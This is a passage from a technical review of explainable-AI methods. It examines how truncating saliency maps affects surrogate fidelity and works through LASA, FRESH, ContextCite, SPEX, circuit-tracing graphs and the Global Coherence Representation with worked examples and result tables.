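| LRP-Transformer CLS | 42.7 | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.2 | 20.8 | 22.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 53.8 | 20.4 | 19.8 |

The first column overstates the leakage because it includes lucky and informed guesses. For feature permutation, which shuffles an input's values and measures the effect on the output, guessing accounts for nearly the whole gap. For the other methods, 11 to 21 points remain after subtracting guesses. These figures are approximate because the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of each class, which changes the probabilities behind an informed guess.

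The conflicting classes are stronger evidence, because guessing from the relevant inputs cannot explain them. They were rare on many of the simpler datasets, but every method could produce them on the datasets that combined AND, OR and XOR gates. In many settings, attention had no such conflicts but still showed a gap in logical accuracy, so its maps probably leaked information in some other way. The researchers also looked for conflicts within single gates whose output decided the class, and found them in 20% to 48% of cases, depending on the method.

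In ANDOR, the pattern of missing values contained information about the class even though the inputs are independent of one another and form no shapes. Leakage therefore isn't limited to the outlines of objects in photographs.

### FRESH: classifying a text from an extract

Retraining can also produce a model for people to use. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) proposed such a system for text, called FRESH, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. A first model reads the whole text, and an attribution method scores its words. A cut based on these scores reduces the text to a short extract, either the highest-scoring words or one continuous passage. A second classifier then trains and makes its predictions on the extracts alone.

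Jain and colleagues call the extract a faithful explanation by construction, because the second classifier receives no other text. The extract is faithful even if the saliency scores are arbitrary, but only to the second classifier's predictions, not the first model's.

The extract can also leak the label. If the scoring step kept a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one, the second classifier could reach perfect accuracy. The explanation would be faithful, since the classifier used the punctuation, but a reader could not learn from it why the review was positive.

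### LASA: simplifying a time series

In 2023, Schwenke and Atzmueller extended Local Attention-based Symbolic Abstraction (LASA), a similar method for time series that they had introduced in 2021. They first replace each measurement with one of three or five levels, train a transformer on the result, and combine its attention weights into one score per time step. LASA keeps steps that score above an upper threshold unchanged and removes those below a lower one. It replaces each run of steps between the two thresholds with a single point at the run's centre, using the run's median value. It then fills gaps between the remaining points by interpolation and masks gaps at either end, where it cannot interpolate.

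With thresholds at 1.25 and 0.67 times the mean score, a short series might change as follows:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, relative to the mean | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Value after | masked | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | masked | masked | masked |

Only three of the eight points remain, at steps 2, 3 and 5, and the point at step 5 replaces steps 4 to 6. The value of 0.5 at step 4 comes from interpolation.

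The researchers completed 170 runs on 37 public datasets and trained a new transformer on each simplified version. The table covers the 38 runs in which the transformer exceeded 75% accuracy before the cut. "Maximum" and "sum" refer to how they combined the attention weights.

| Upper and lower threshold | Attention combined by | Data removed (%) | Accuracy change (points) | Fidelity on test data (%) |
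|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.83 × mean | Maximum | 56 | −11.1 | 77 |
| 1.00 and 0.83 × mean | Sum | 48 | −7.1 | 82 |
| 1.25 and 0.67 × mean | Maximum | 70 | −10.2 | 77 |
| 1.25 and 0.67 × mean | Sum | 92 | −26.6 | 62 |
| 0.50 and 0.33 × maximum | Maximum | 58 | −16.6 | 72 |
| 0.50 and 0.33 × maximum | Sum | 4 | −4.4 | 87 |
| 0.56 × maximum, no lower threshold | Maximum | 64 | −17.8 | 70 |
| 0.56 × maximum, no lower threshold | Sum | 6 | −2.2 | 88 |

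Over all 170 runs the losses were smaller, probably because many of the original models were poor and had less accuracy to lose. For example, with the first pair of thresholds, accuracy fell by 3.6 points using the maximum and 2.6 using the sum. The paper highlights a data reduction of up to 92% and an accuracy loss as low as "0.0083%", but these results come from different settings. The 0.0083 is on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss is 0.83 percentage points, and the setting that achieved it removed only 6% of the data.

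The results do not include a comparison with random removal, so it is hard to tell how much the attention scores contributed. Neighbouring measurements in a time series are often similar, and interpolation can restore much of a smooth curve, so removing half the steps at random might also have reduced accuracy only slightly.

The fidelity figures are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Even when LASA removed only 4% to 6% of the data, the new transformer disagreed with the old one on 12% to 13% of the test cases. Much of that disagreement probably comes from training a second network, which rarely gives identical predictions. The researchers also trained a classifier on the original data using shapelets, which are characteristic short stretches of the series, and no saliency scores. It agreed with the transformer on 78% of the test cases, slightly more than the two LASA models that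 agreed with it on 77%. Agreement at that level is therefore weak evidence that LASA kept what the transformer relied on, since two accurate models agree whenever both are right.

When the researchers trained shapelet classifiers on the simplified series, accuracy dropped sharply even where LASA had removed little. A new transformer trained on the same data lost much less accuracy. Whether enough information appears to survive a cut therefore depends partly on the kind of model trained on what remains.

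### LASA on earthquake recordings

In *Identifying Informative Nodes in Attributed Spatial Sensor Networks* (2023), Schwenke, Bloemheuvel and Atzmueller used LASA to select seismic stations instead of time steps. Their model takes the first ten seconds of an earthquake recorded at 39 stations in Italy and predicts how strongly the ground will shake at each one. They used a single threshold, masked the stations below it without interpolating, and retrained the model.

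With the threshold at the mean attention score, LASA removed 91% of the data on one network and 92% on the other, leaving recordings from only three or four stations per earthquake. The mean squared error rose from 0.173 to 0.189 on the first network, where the earthquakes came from a small region, but fell from 0.269 to 0.233 on the second, which covered a larger area. Schwenke and colleagues suggest that distant stations on the second network had added more noise than information.

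The improvement is useful for forecasting, but it also means the new model does not simply reproduce the original. The researchers report each model's error but not how closely the two models' predictions agree, so the new model's fidelity as a surrogate is unknown.

The mask may also help the new model, because the selected stations were usually close to the epicentre and their positions alone indicate roughly where the earthquake began. The low error shows that a few recordings and their positions contain enough information to predict the shaking well, but not that the original model relied on those recordings, since the new model could have learned to use them differently.

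## Local additive surrogates built from a truncated map

A saliency map can also serve as a surrogate without any retraining. Let zᵢ be 1 when region i is present and 0 when it is hidden. The scores φᵢ then define a simple model:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

where the constant φ₀ is the original model's output with every region hidden. This surrogate covers one input and its masked versions, not a whole dataset.

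To measure its fidelity, a researcher hides random sets of regions, runs the original model f on each masked input, and computes

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(z)-g(z))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(z))}.$$

A surrogate that always predicts the average output gets 0. A worse one gets a negative score, and there is no lower limit.

### Completeness and the cost of a cut

For this surrogate, completeness means that

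$$\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = f(1,\dots,1),$$

so the prediction is right when every region is present. The choice of φ₀ also makes it right when every region is hidden. Six regions have 64 masked versions, counting these two, and completeness alone does not ensure a correct prediction for any of the other 62.

Dropping regions from the surrogate lowers its prediction for the full input by the sum of their scores. A cut therefore preserves completeness only if the dropped scores add up to zero. In the six-region example, this happens when the cut keeps A and B, because 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0, so the surrogate still predicts 0.80 for the full image. The prediction becomes 0.90 if the cut keeps A, B and C, and 0.60 if the cut keeps A, B and F.

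The error over all masked versions has a simple formula when the original model is additive and each region is independently present with probability one half. For one masked version, the error is the sum of φᵢzᵢ over the dropped regions. Each zᵢ has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, so this sum has mean ½Σφᵢ and variance ¼Σφᵢ². The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the mean:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{4}\left[\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i^2 + \Big(\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i\Big)^2\right].$$

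The second term arises because the truncated surrogate's average error is not zero. Adding half the sum of the dropped scores to the constant φ₀ removes that term. The kept scores need no refitting here, because each region's presence is independent of the others.

The variance of the full model is a quarter of the sum of all six squared scores, or 0.395/4 = 0.099. The three kept sets that the earlier cutting rules produced then compare as follows:

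| Kept set | Sum of dropped scores | Sum of their squares | R² | R² after refitting | Full-image prediction | Prediction after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 0.055 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A, B, C | −0.10 | 0.045 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| A, B, F | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Without refitting, the two terms in the brackets add up to 0.055 in every row, so the three surrogates tie. With refitting, the set containing A, B and F is clearly the best, although its prediction for the full image is the furthest from 0.80.

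A surrogate that matches the model exactly on the full image can still be worse than one that doesn't. A researcher who checked only the full image would choose the surrogate with A and B, because its prediction there is exact. But if F alone is hidden, the true output rises to 1.00, while this surrogate still predicts 0.80 and the refitted surrogate with A, B and F predicts 0.90.

After refitting, the error is a quarter of the sum of the squared scores of the dropped regions. The best set of any given size for this surrogate therefore contains the regions with the largest absolute scores, as long as the kept scores retain their signs.

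The result also depends on how many regions the test hides. If each region is present with probability p, the error becomes

$$p(1-p)\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i^2 + p^2\Big(\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i\Big)^2.$$

At p = 0.9, the R² without refitting the constant is still 0.86 for A and B, but it drops to 0.66 for A, B and C, and to 0.05 for A, B and F. With refitting, the values stay at 0.86, 0.89 and 0.96 respectively for every p. Two studies could therefore report very different fidelities for the same truncated map just because only one refitted the constant.

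### Why interactions break the formula

The formula assumes that each region contributes the same amount whichever others are present. The function (x₁ − x₂)², Cai and colleagues' example of cancelling effects, violates this assumption. SHAP, like Integrated Gradients, gives both variables a score of 0, so the formula predicts that dropping them adds no error. But the output is 1 whenever exactly one variable is present, which is half the time, so the surrogate has an average squared error of 0.5 and an R² of −1. Changing the weights would not reduce the error, because the best linear surrogate for this function is a constant.

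A map can satisfy completeness and still make a very poor surrogate. Suppose a text has five words and the model outputs 1 only if all five are present, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, SHAP gives each word a score of 0.2. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. But when only four words are present, the surrogate predicts 0.8 and the true output is 0. Over random masks, the surrogate's R² is −7.9.

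Truncating this map until all five scores are zero improves the surrogate's fidelity. The surrogate then predicts 0 for every version, which is right in 31 of 32 cases, and R² rises to −0.03. This gain doesn't indicate a better explanation, because the empty map gives no information about any word.

To see why this can happen, let r be the error of the uncut surrogate, f − g, and let d be the contribution of the dropped regions. The error after the cut is

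$$\mathbb{E}[(r+d)^2] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[rd] + \mathbb{E}[d^2].$$

The truncation formula gives only the last term. In an additive model with correct scores, r is zero, so the other terms vanish. With interactions, the middle term can be negative and larger in magnitude than the last, in which case truncating the map reduces the total error.

The middle term is always zero if the weights and constant come from a least-squares fit to uniformly random masks, because the remaining error is then uncorrelated with the presence of any region. Truncating such a surrogate can only reduce its fidelity, and the truncation formula gives the exact loss. For the five-word model, the least-squares weight of each word is 1/16 and R² is 0.16, the highest any additive surrogate can achieve.

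### Fitting a sparse surrogate directly

A researcher can fit a sparse surrogate to the original model's outputs on masked inputs instead of truncating a finished map. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a well-known example. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) describes LIME as fitting a sparse linear model with LASSO, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, and giving more weight to inputs with fewer masked parts.

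In the simplest case, direct fitting has no advantage over a cut. Suppose the model is additive, the masks are uniformly random and there are enough of them to make sampling error negligible. A common form of LASSO then minimises

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_i (w_i-\phi_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|,$$

where the factor of 1/8 combines the usual one half with the variance of 1/4. The solution is soft thresholding at 4λ. With λ = 0.0375, the six-region model gets the same weights as in the earlier example of soft thresholding at 0.15, which kept A, B and F. Even with the best constant, R² is only 0.79, because the penalty shrinks the kept weights. Using LASSO to select the regions and then refitting their weights without the penalty raises it to 0.96. LIME's original feature selection works in these two stages.

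Direct fitting becomes useful when effects interact, because it chooses the weights that best predict the output, and when each run of the model is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used it to find which sentences in a document led a language model to write a particular statement. Their method has four steps:

1. Remove random sets of sentences from the document.
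2. Compute the probability p that the model would still write the same statement.
3. Convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a sparse linear surrogate with LASSO and use its weights as the saliency scores.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Ordinary least squares would have had 99 unknowns and only 32 equations, so infinitely many surrogates would have fitted the data perfectly. The penalty makes the problem solvable if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually the case. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. In the example, two sentences explained most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

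*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same procedure for individual tokens, with λ = 0.01. If the inputs are coded as 0 and 1, this λ would correspond to a soft threshold of about 0.04 on the log-odds scale when there are many runs. With few runs, chance also affects which weights remain nonzero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and news summaries with two language models. With 32 runs per response, it matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. One of their two measures, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the actual probabilities after random removals. A high score therefore shows that the surrogate ranks the masked versions well, but not that its predicted values are accurate.

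Kang and colleagues measured fidelity itself, as R², though they call it faithfulness. They tested each surrogate on 10,000 random masks per text. The Banzhaf values in the table come from a linear regression on uniformly random masks. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues developed, also includes interactions.

| Texts and number of parts | SHAP | LIME | Banzhaf | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
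| Film reviews, 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Multi-document questions, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Multi-document questions, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Reading comprehension, 256–511 words | −5.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The scores in the SHAP column often predict worse than a constant would, which shows how little completeness guarantees. Kang and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the scores are meant to provide only completeness. The comparison does put SHAP at a disadvantage, because its estimation procedure gives most weight to versions with very few or very many hidden words, whereas the test hides about half of them. The test also measures how the model responds to badly damaged text, which may differ from how it responds to small changes in a normal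 review.

The gap between the linear methods and SPEX comes from interactions. In "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, although the positive meaning comes from the combination. SPEX represents such combinations with a different set of building blocks:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),$$

where S is the set of parts present and T runs over all possible sets of parts. Each building block is either +1 or −1, and over uniformly random masks any two of them are uncorrelated. Dropping some of the coefficients F(T), other than the constant, therefore adds an error of exactly

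$$\sum_{T\ \text{dropped}} F(T)^2.$$

In an additive model, the coefficient of a single region is −φᵢ/2, so this extends the refitted truncation formula to interactions. The function (x₁ − x₂)², which no additive surrogate can capture, needs only a constant and one coefficient for the pair. On the longest film reviews, SPEX used about 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than the number of words.

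SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs per text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by fitting small decision trees to the model's outputs and extracting the coefficients from the trees. It kept only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to match the fidelity of the full set on film reviews and image captions. It then refitted the kept coefficients by regression whenever this lowered the error on held-out masks. Refitting can help because the coefficients extracted from the trees are only estimates.

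ProxySPEX's fidelity was about 15–25% higher than LASSO's on average across four datasets. As the number of masks grew, LASSO levelled off while ProxySPEX kept improving. More data can make a linear surrogate's weights more precise but cannot add the interactions that the surrogate leaves out.

### Pruned attribution graphs in language models

Researchers also truncate surrogates of a language model's internal computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced parts of Anthropic's models with sparse, more interpretable features and drew graphs of how these features affect one another and the output for a given prompt. Error nodes in the graph stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output, and then the edges with about 98% of the remaining influence.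 This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes. They also report a completeness score, which differs from completeness as defined above. It is the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for, and it counts pruned nodes as errors. For one prompt it changed as follows:

| Node influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 55 |
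| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that the graph traces all the way from the prompt to the output. Pruning can only lower this score, because removing a node cuts every path through that node. On another prompt, two kinds of features had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Both scores are computed from the sizes of the edges, without running the pruned graph, so neither measures fidelity. Before pruning, the surrogate matches the model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes make up any difference. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the surrogate and the original model, the differences between them grew from layer to layer. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, obtained simpler graphs by retraining GPT-2 to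 use only 0.22% of its attention connections, but these graphs describe the retrained model, not the original. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, come closer to measuring fidelity by searching for the part of the network, of a given size, that best reproduces the full output. They found that a small part, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the top of the model's output distribution.

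## Global surrogates built from many saliency maps

An additive surrogate built from one saliency map covers only the input that the map explains and masked versions of that input. A global surrogate has to predict the model's output for any input, including those without a saliency map. Researchers can build one by pooling the maps from a training set, but a score then has to mean the same thing in every map.

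### How the Global Coherence Representation works

The Global Coherence Representation (GCR), which Schwenke and Atzmueller introduced in 2021 and extended in 2023, is a set of tables, one per class, that record how highly each value scored at each position. Building and using it takes five steps:

1. Standardise every time series and replace each measurement with one of a few symbols, such as low, medium and high, as in LASA.
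2. Train the model on the symbols.
3. Compute a saliency map for every training input.
4. Add each score to the table for the input's class, in the cell for its position and symbol.
5. To classify a new input, look up the cells for its symbols, add up their values, and divide by the largest sum that the table allows.

If P_i^c(v) is the value in class c's table for symbol v at position i, the result for an input x with n positions is

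$$S^c(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i^c(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_v P_i^c(v)}.$$

This membership score is 1 when every position has the symbol with the highest value for that class. The GCR picks the class with the highest score, without needing the original model or a new saliency map.

For example, suppose a model classifies series of three steps, each low (L) or high (H), using only the second step. It predicts class 1 if that step is L and class 2 if it is H. Suppose also that the attribution method is poor and gives the second step the lowest score in every map.

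| Class | Input | Number of copies | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H L L | 2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 1 | L L H | 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
| 2 | L H H | 2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
| 2 | H H L | 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |

Each cell can hold either the sum of the scores or their average, which is the sum divided by the number of times the symbol occurred there.

| Cell | Class 1, sum | Class 2, sum | Class 1, average | Class 2, average |
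|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, H | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 1, L | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Step 2, H | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Step 2, L | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Step 3, H | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 3, L | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Largest possible total | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With sums, the input H H L gets (1.0 + 0 + 0.6)/2.2 = 0.73 for class 1 and (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3)/2.2 = 0.64 for class 2, so the GCR wrongly picks class 1. With averages, the input gets 0.67 and 0.83, so the GCR picks class 2, as the model does. The averages at steps 1 and 3 are the same in both classes, so only step 2 affects the choice, despite its low scores.

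A sum combines how often a symbol occurs with how highly it scores, while an average leaves out the frequency. Sums therefore limit the influence of a rare symbol with one extreme score, but they can also work well when the scores contribute nothing. If every score in the example is replaced by 1, the summed table merely counts symbols, and it classifies all six inputs correctly:

| Version of the GCR | Agreement with the model |
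|---|---|
| Summed scores | 4 of 6 |
| Averaged scores | 6 of 6 |
| Summed scores, cut at the mean | 4 of 6 |
| Averaged scores, cut at the mean | Tie on every input |
| Counts only | 6 of 6 |

The thresholded GCR ignores every score below a cutoff when adding up the tables. In the example, a cutoff at the mean score of 0.33 keeps only the scores of 0.5. The summed version makes the same predictions as before, but the averaged version loses step 2, the only step that separated the classes.

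### Pairs of positions

The table above is the first-order form of the GCR, called the Global Trend Matrix (GTM). The pairwise form, the Full Coherence Attention Matrix (FCAM), has a cell for each pair of positions and each pair of symbols:

$$S^c(x) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} P_{ij}^c(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\max_{u,v} P_{ij}^c(u,v)}.$$

Attention suits the pairwise form because each weight already links two positions. However, the pairwise form is much larger. With five symbols and 100 time steps, it has 250,000 cells per class, compared with 500 in the first-order form. The denominator also becomes approximate, because the best pair for steps 1 and 2 may have a high value at step 1 while the best pair for steps 1 and 3 has a low one.

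Some models need the pairwise form. Take an XOR gate with two inputs, which is true when exactly one of them is high. In the first-order form, the membership score for "true" minus the score for "false" is a sum of one term per input, d(x₁, x₂) = a(x₁) + b(x₂). It follows that

$$d(H,L) + d(L,H) = d(H,H) + d(L,L).$$

To match the gate, both terms on the left would have to be positive and both on the right negative, which is impossible. So the first-order GCR can get at most three of the four cases right, whatever saliency scores go into it. Low fidelity may therefore result from the surrogate's form rather than from the maps.

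The normalisation can cause errors too. Schwenke and Atzmueller tested the GCR on sequences of ten zeros and ones, where the class was the number of ones. The transformer exceeded 98% accuracy, but the GCR reached only 31%, and 25% when its training set contained every possible sequence. A simple calculation suggests that the normalisation is responsible. In the class with five ones, zeros and ones are equally common at every position, so if they have equal scores, every input reaches the largest possible total and gets a membership score of 1. The GCR then puts nearly every sequence in that class and is right for 252 of the 1,024, or 24.6%.

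The task became easier when the researchers asked only whether a sequence had at least five ones. The GCR then reached up to 89% accuracy, but this fell to 79% when the training set contained every sequence.

### Fidelity and accuracy on real time series

The 2023 experiments used the same 170 runs on 37 datasets as the tests of LASA. In the 38 runs where the transformer exceeded 75% accuracy, the summed pairwise GCR was 4 to 5 points less accurate than the transformer, depending on how the researchers combined the attention weights. The averaged pairwise version lost 12 to 16 points, and the first-order versions lost 9 to 16. The ranking of the versions varied between datasets, so the researchers used the best-performing version in each case for their later comparisons, which raises the GCR's figures.

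A GCR is a surrogate for the transformer if it is built from the transformer's predictions instead of the true labels, which would make it a second classifier for the same task. The table gives each classifier's fidelity, which is the share of test cases in which it predicted the same class as the transformer, averaged over the 38 runs. The comparison classifier again uses shapelets and no saliency scores.

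| Classifier | Built from true labels (%) | Built from the transformer's predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapelets on the symbols | 77.0 | 84.7 |
| GCR | 79.0 | 86.1 |
| Best of several GCR types | 84.5 | 87.9 |

Using the transformer's predictions raised the GCR's fidelity by 7 points and the shapelet classifier's by nearly 8. The GCR led by only 1.4 points, with standard deviations of 12 to 15 points between runs, so these runs provide little evidence that attention scores improved the surrogate. Over all 170 runs, the GCR's lead was larger, at 86.2% against 80.3%. The shapelet classifier matched the transformer almost perfectly on the training data, but its fidelity fell more than the GCR's on new data.

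The GCR was most reliable when its membership score was most certain. With the best type chosen in each case, agreement across all runs rose from about 88% on the full test set to 94% on the more certain half and 98% on the most certain tenth. Users can therefore identify some of the predictions for which the surrogate is unreliable.

The model in these comparisons is a transformer trained on symbols. In the 38 runs, transformers trained on five symbols agreed with those trained on the raw measurements in 79% of test cases, and those trained on three symbols did so in 72%. The GCR built from true labels agreed with the symbol-trained transformer in 79% of cases but with the raw-data transformer in 70%. Anyone who wants to explain a model already in use would also have to account for the change from raw measurements to symbols.

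The thresholded GCR's cutoff is based on the average attention over the whole training set, and the researchers tried three settings, labelled 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. In LASA, such numbers divide the average. If they do here too, the cutoffs are 1.00, 0.77 and 0.63 times the average. The table gives accuracy relative to the transformer.

| Version | 38 accurate runs (points) | All 170 runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
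| No cut | −2.6 | +5.9 |
| Setting 1.0 | −5.1 | +4.7 |
| Setting 1.3 | −2.5 | +5.9 |
| Setting 1.6 | −2.5 | +5.9 |

The two milder cuts changed almost nothing, while the strictest lowered scores by about 2.5 points in the accurate runs. The gains in the last column come from the many transformers that had trained badly. A surrogate that is more accurate than its model must sometimes disagree with it.

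Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that the higher attention values contain most of the information needed for classification. Their result supports the weaker claim that the GCR still works without many of the low values. As with LASA, removing the same number of values at random might also have done little harm.

The main results compare the cut and uncut versions by accuracy, which puts only loose bounds on their fidelity. The transformers in the 38 runs averaged 84.5% accuracy. Given the accuracy losses in the table, the uncut GCR could agree with them in 67% to 97% of cases, and the most strictly cut version in 64% to 95%. The cut could therefore have raised fidelity while lowering accuracy.

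Attention often highlights a time step whatever the class, so the researchers also tried a penalty that subtracts part of each score from the matching cell in the other classes' tables. For GCRs built from true labels, this did raise measured fidelity, from 79.0% to between 81.6% and 82.4%, depending on the type of penalty. Unlike a threshold on score size, the penalty takes differences between classes into account.

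### Local ranking and global fidelity on logic data

In their 2025 study, Schwenke and Atzmueller built GCRs from 14 attribution methods on the ANDOR datasets, this time using averaged scores. They label the results as accuracy in the table and fidelity in the text. The two are the same here because the models classified every test case correctly.

The last column repeats the local failure rate from the earlier discussion of signs. This is the share of samples in which a needed input scored below an irrelevant one. Lower is better in this column, and higher is better in the other two.

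| Method | Pairwise fidelity (%) | First-order fidelity (%) | Local failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 76.5 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.6 | 67.0 | 46.5 |
| LRP-Rollout | 70.5 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| LRP-Transformer | 69.2 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 67.3 | 61.4 | 50.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 67.0 | 51.1 | 45.2 |
| LRP-Full | 66.2 | 55.7 | 46.0 |
| Feature permutation | 64.0 | 58.2 | 35.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 63.4 | 50.1 | 26.4 |
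| DeepLift | 62.3 | 58.0 | 32.2 |
| SHAP-IQ | 60.5 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| LRP-Transformer CLS | 60.4 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 58.7 | 49.5 | 27.6 |
| Deconvolution | 58.1 | 50.0 | 31.9 |

Integrated Gradients ranked the inputs best within each sample but came ninth in pairwise fidelity. Attention came first in pairwise fidelity but failed locally in nearly half the samples. Across the 14 methods, the rank correlation between local success and pairwise fidelity was −0.29, so a method's high local ranking was no reason to expect a good global surrogate from it.

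Grad-CAM gives only one score per input. Copying its map into every row of a square matrix made it pairwise and raised its fidelity from 67.0% to 74.6%. The copies contain no new scores. The extra information about interactions comes from pooling many maps, because the pairwise table stores the average score of one input separately for each value of another.

The results also varied with the type of logic. KernelSHAP, SHAP-IQ and feature permutation did especially well on datasets that combined AND and OR gates but often did poorly on other datasets. XOR gates were hard for every method.

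All the figures are low in absolute terms because the classes are uneven. For instance, an AND gate with four inputs is false in 15 of 16 cases. Calculated from the definitions of all 21 datasets, the average accuracy of always guessing the more common class is about 77%, roughly the same as that of the best surrogate in the table. The comparison is approximate because the published averages leave out models that made mistakes. Still, the results are more useful for comparing attribution methods than for showing that any of these surrogates reproduces its model well.

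### When scores are comparable between inputs

Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that Integrated Gradients did poorly because its scores are not comparable between samples. In the three-step example, if the method returned scores ten times as large for one of the two H L L inputs, the ranking within that map would stay the same, and so would the result of a rank-based masking test. But the averaged GCR would misclassify L L H and H H L, and its agreement with the model would fall from six of six to four.

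Integrated Gradients can produce such differences even when it works as intended, because completeness makes its scores have a larger sum when the output changes more. In the example, dividing each map by its total would fix the GCR. On real data, this division would also give an input with little to explain as much weight as any other.

Attention is less prone to this problem. Each row of an attention table adds up to 1, so the sum over all heads and layers is the same for every input of the same length. But this cannot fully explain the results, because Grad-CAM has no fixed total and still came second in pairwise fidelity.

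Another explanation is the treatment of signs. The researchers took absolute values only for Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and deconvolution, because this gave the best local ranking. These methods have the three lowest first-order fidelities, all close to 50%. If a high value scores +0.5 for a class and a low value scores −0.5, both become 0.5, and the averaged table loses the difference between them. Absolute values may therefore have improved the local ranking while removing information the global surrogate needed. Testing this would require building the same GCRs from signed scores.

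Whether scores are comparable across samples also affects thresholding. The 2023 version uses a single cutoff, which can remove an input entirely if all its scores are small. The 2025 version avoids this by setting each sample's cutoff at the score of its highest-scoring irrelevant input, but the remaining scores still enter the tables at their original size.

### What the cut removes on logic data

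When Schwenke and Atzmueller applied this per-sample cut, the fidelity of the GCR fell for some attribution methods and stayed the same or rose for others. They say the cut may have removed noise where fidelity held up or improved, and that fidelity fell where the scores of irrelevant inputs had contained some of the information that separated the classes.

Noise that is the same for every value of an input can still distort a GCR. Suppose the relevant inputs give an example 0.6 for class 1 and 0.7 for class 2, each out of a possible 1.0. If an irrelevant input always scores 1.0 in class 1 and 0 in class 2, the membership score for class 1 rises to (0.6 + 1.0)/(1.0 + 1.0) = 0.8, while class 2 stays at 0.7. The GCR then switches from class 2, the correct answer, to class 1. Removing the irrelevant scores reverses the error.

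The scores of irrelevant inputs can also carry information about the class, even though the values of those inputs have no effect on it. Suppose an irrelevant input scores 0.4 whenever a relevant one supports the predicted class and 0.1 whenever it does not. In the pairwise form, the average score of the irrelevant input then depends on both the relevant value and the class, so it helps the GCR predict correctly. This resembles the leakage found when retraining on masked inputs, where the pattern of masked inputs carries the information.

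In that case, the uncut surrogate has higher fidelity but misrepresents the model, because it assigns importance to inputs that are irrelevant to the class. The lower fidelity after the cut more fairly measures how much the relevant inputs' scores can explain.

A third possible cause of a fall in fidelity is that the cut removes not only all the irrelevant inputs but also any relevant input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Local failure rates were between 26% and 53%, so this must have happened often. Removing only the irrelevant inputs would separate this loss from the other two effects. Like the 2025 cutoff, this is possible on ANDOR but rarely on real data.

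### A minimum standard for pooled scores

The three-step example also shows why a GCR needs a baseline. Counting symbols gave better agreement than adding up their saliency scores, so the scores made the surrogate worse. A GCR that reaches 80% fidelity on real data may likewise get most of that fidelity from how often each symbol occurs in each class.

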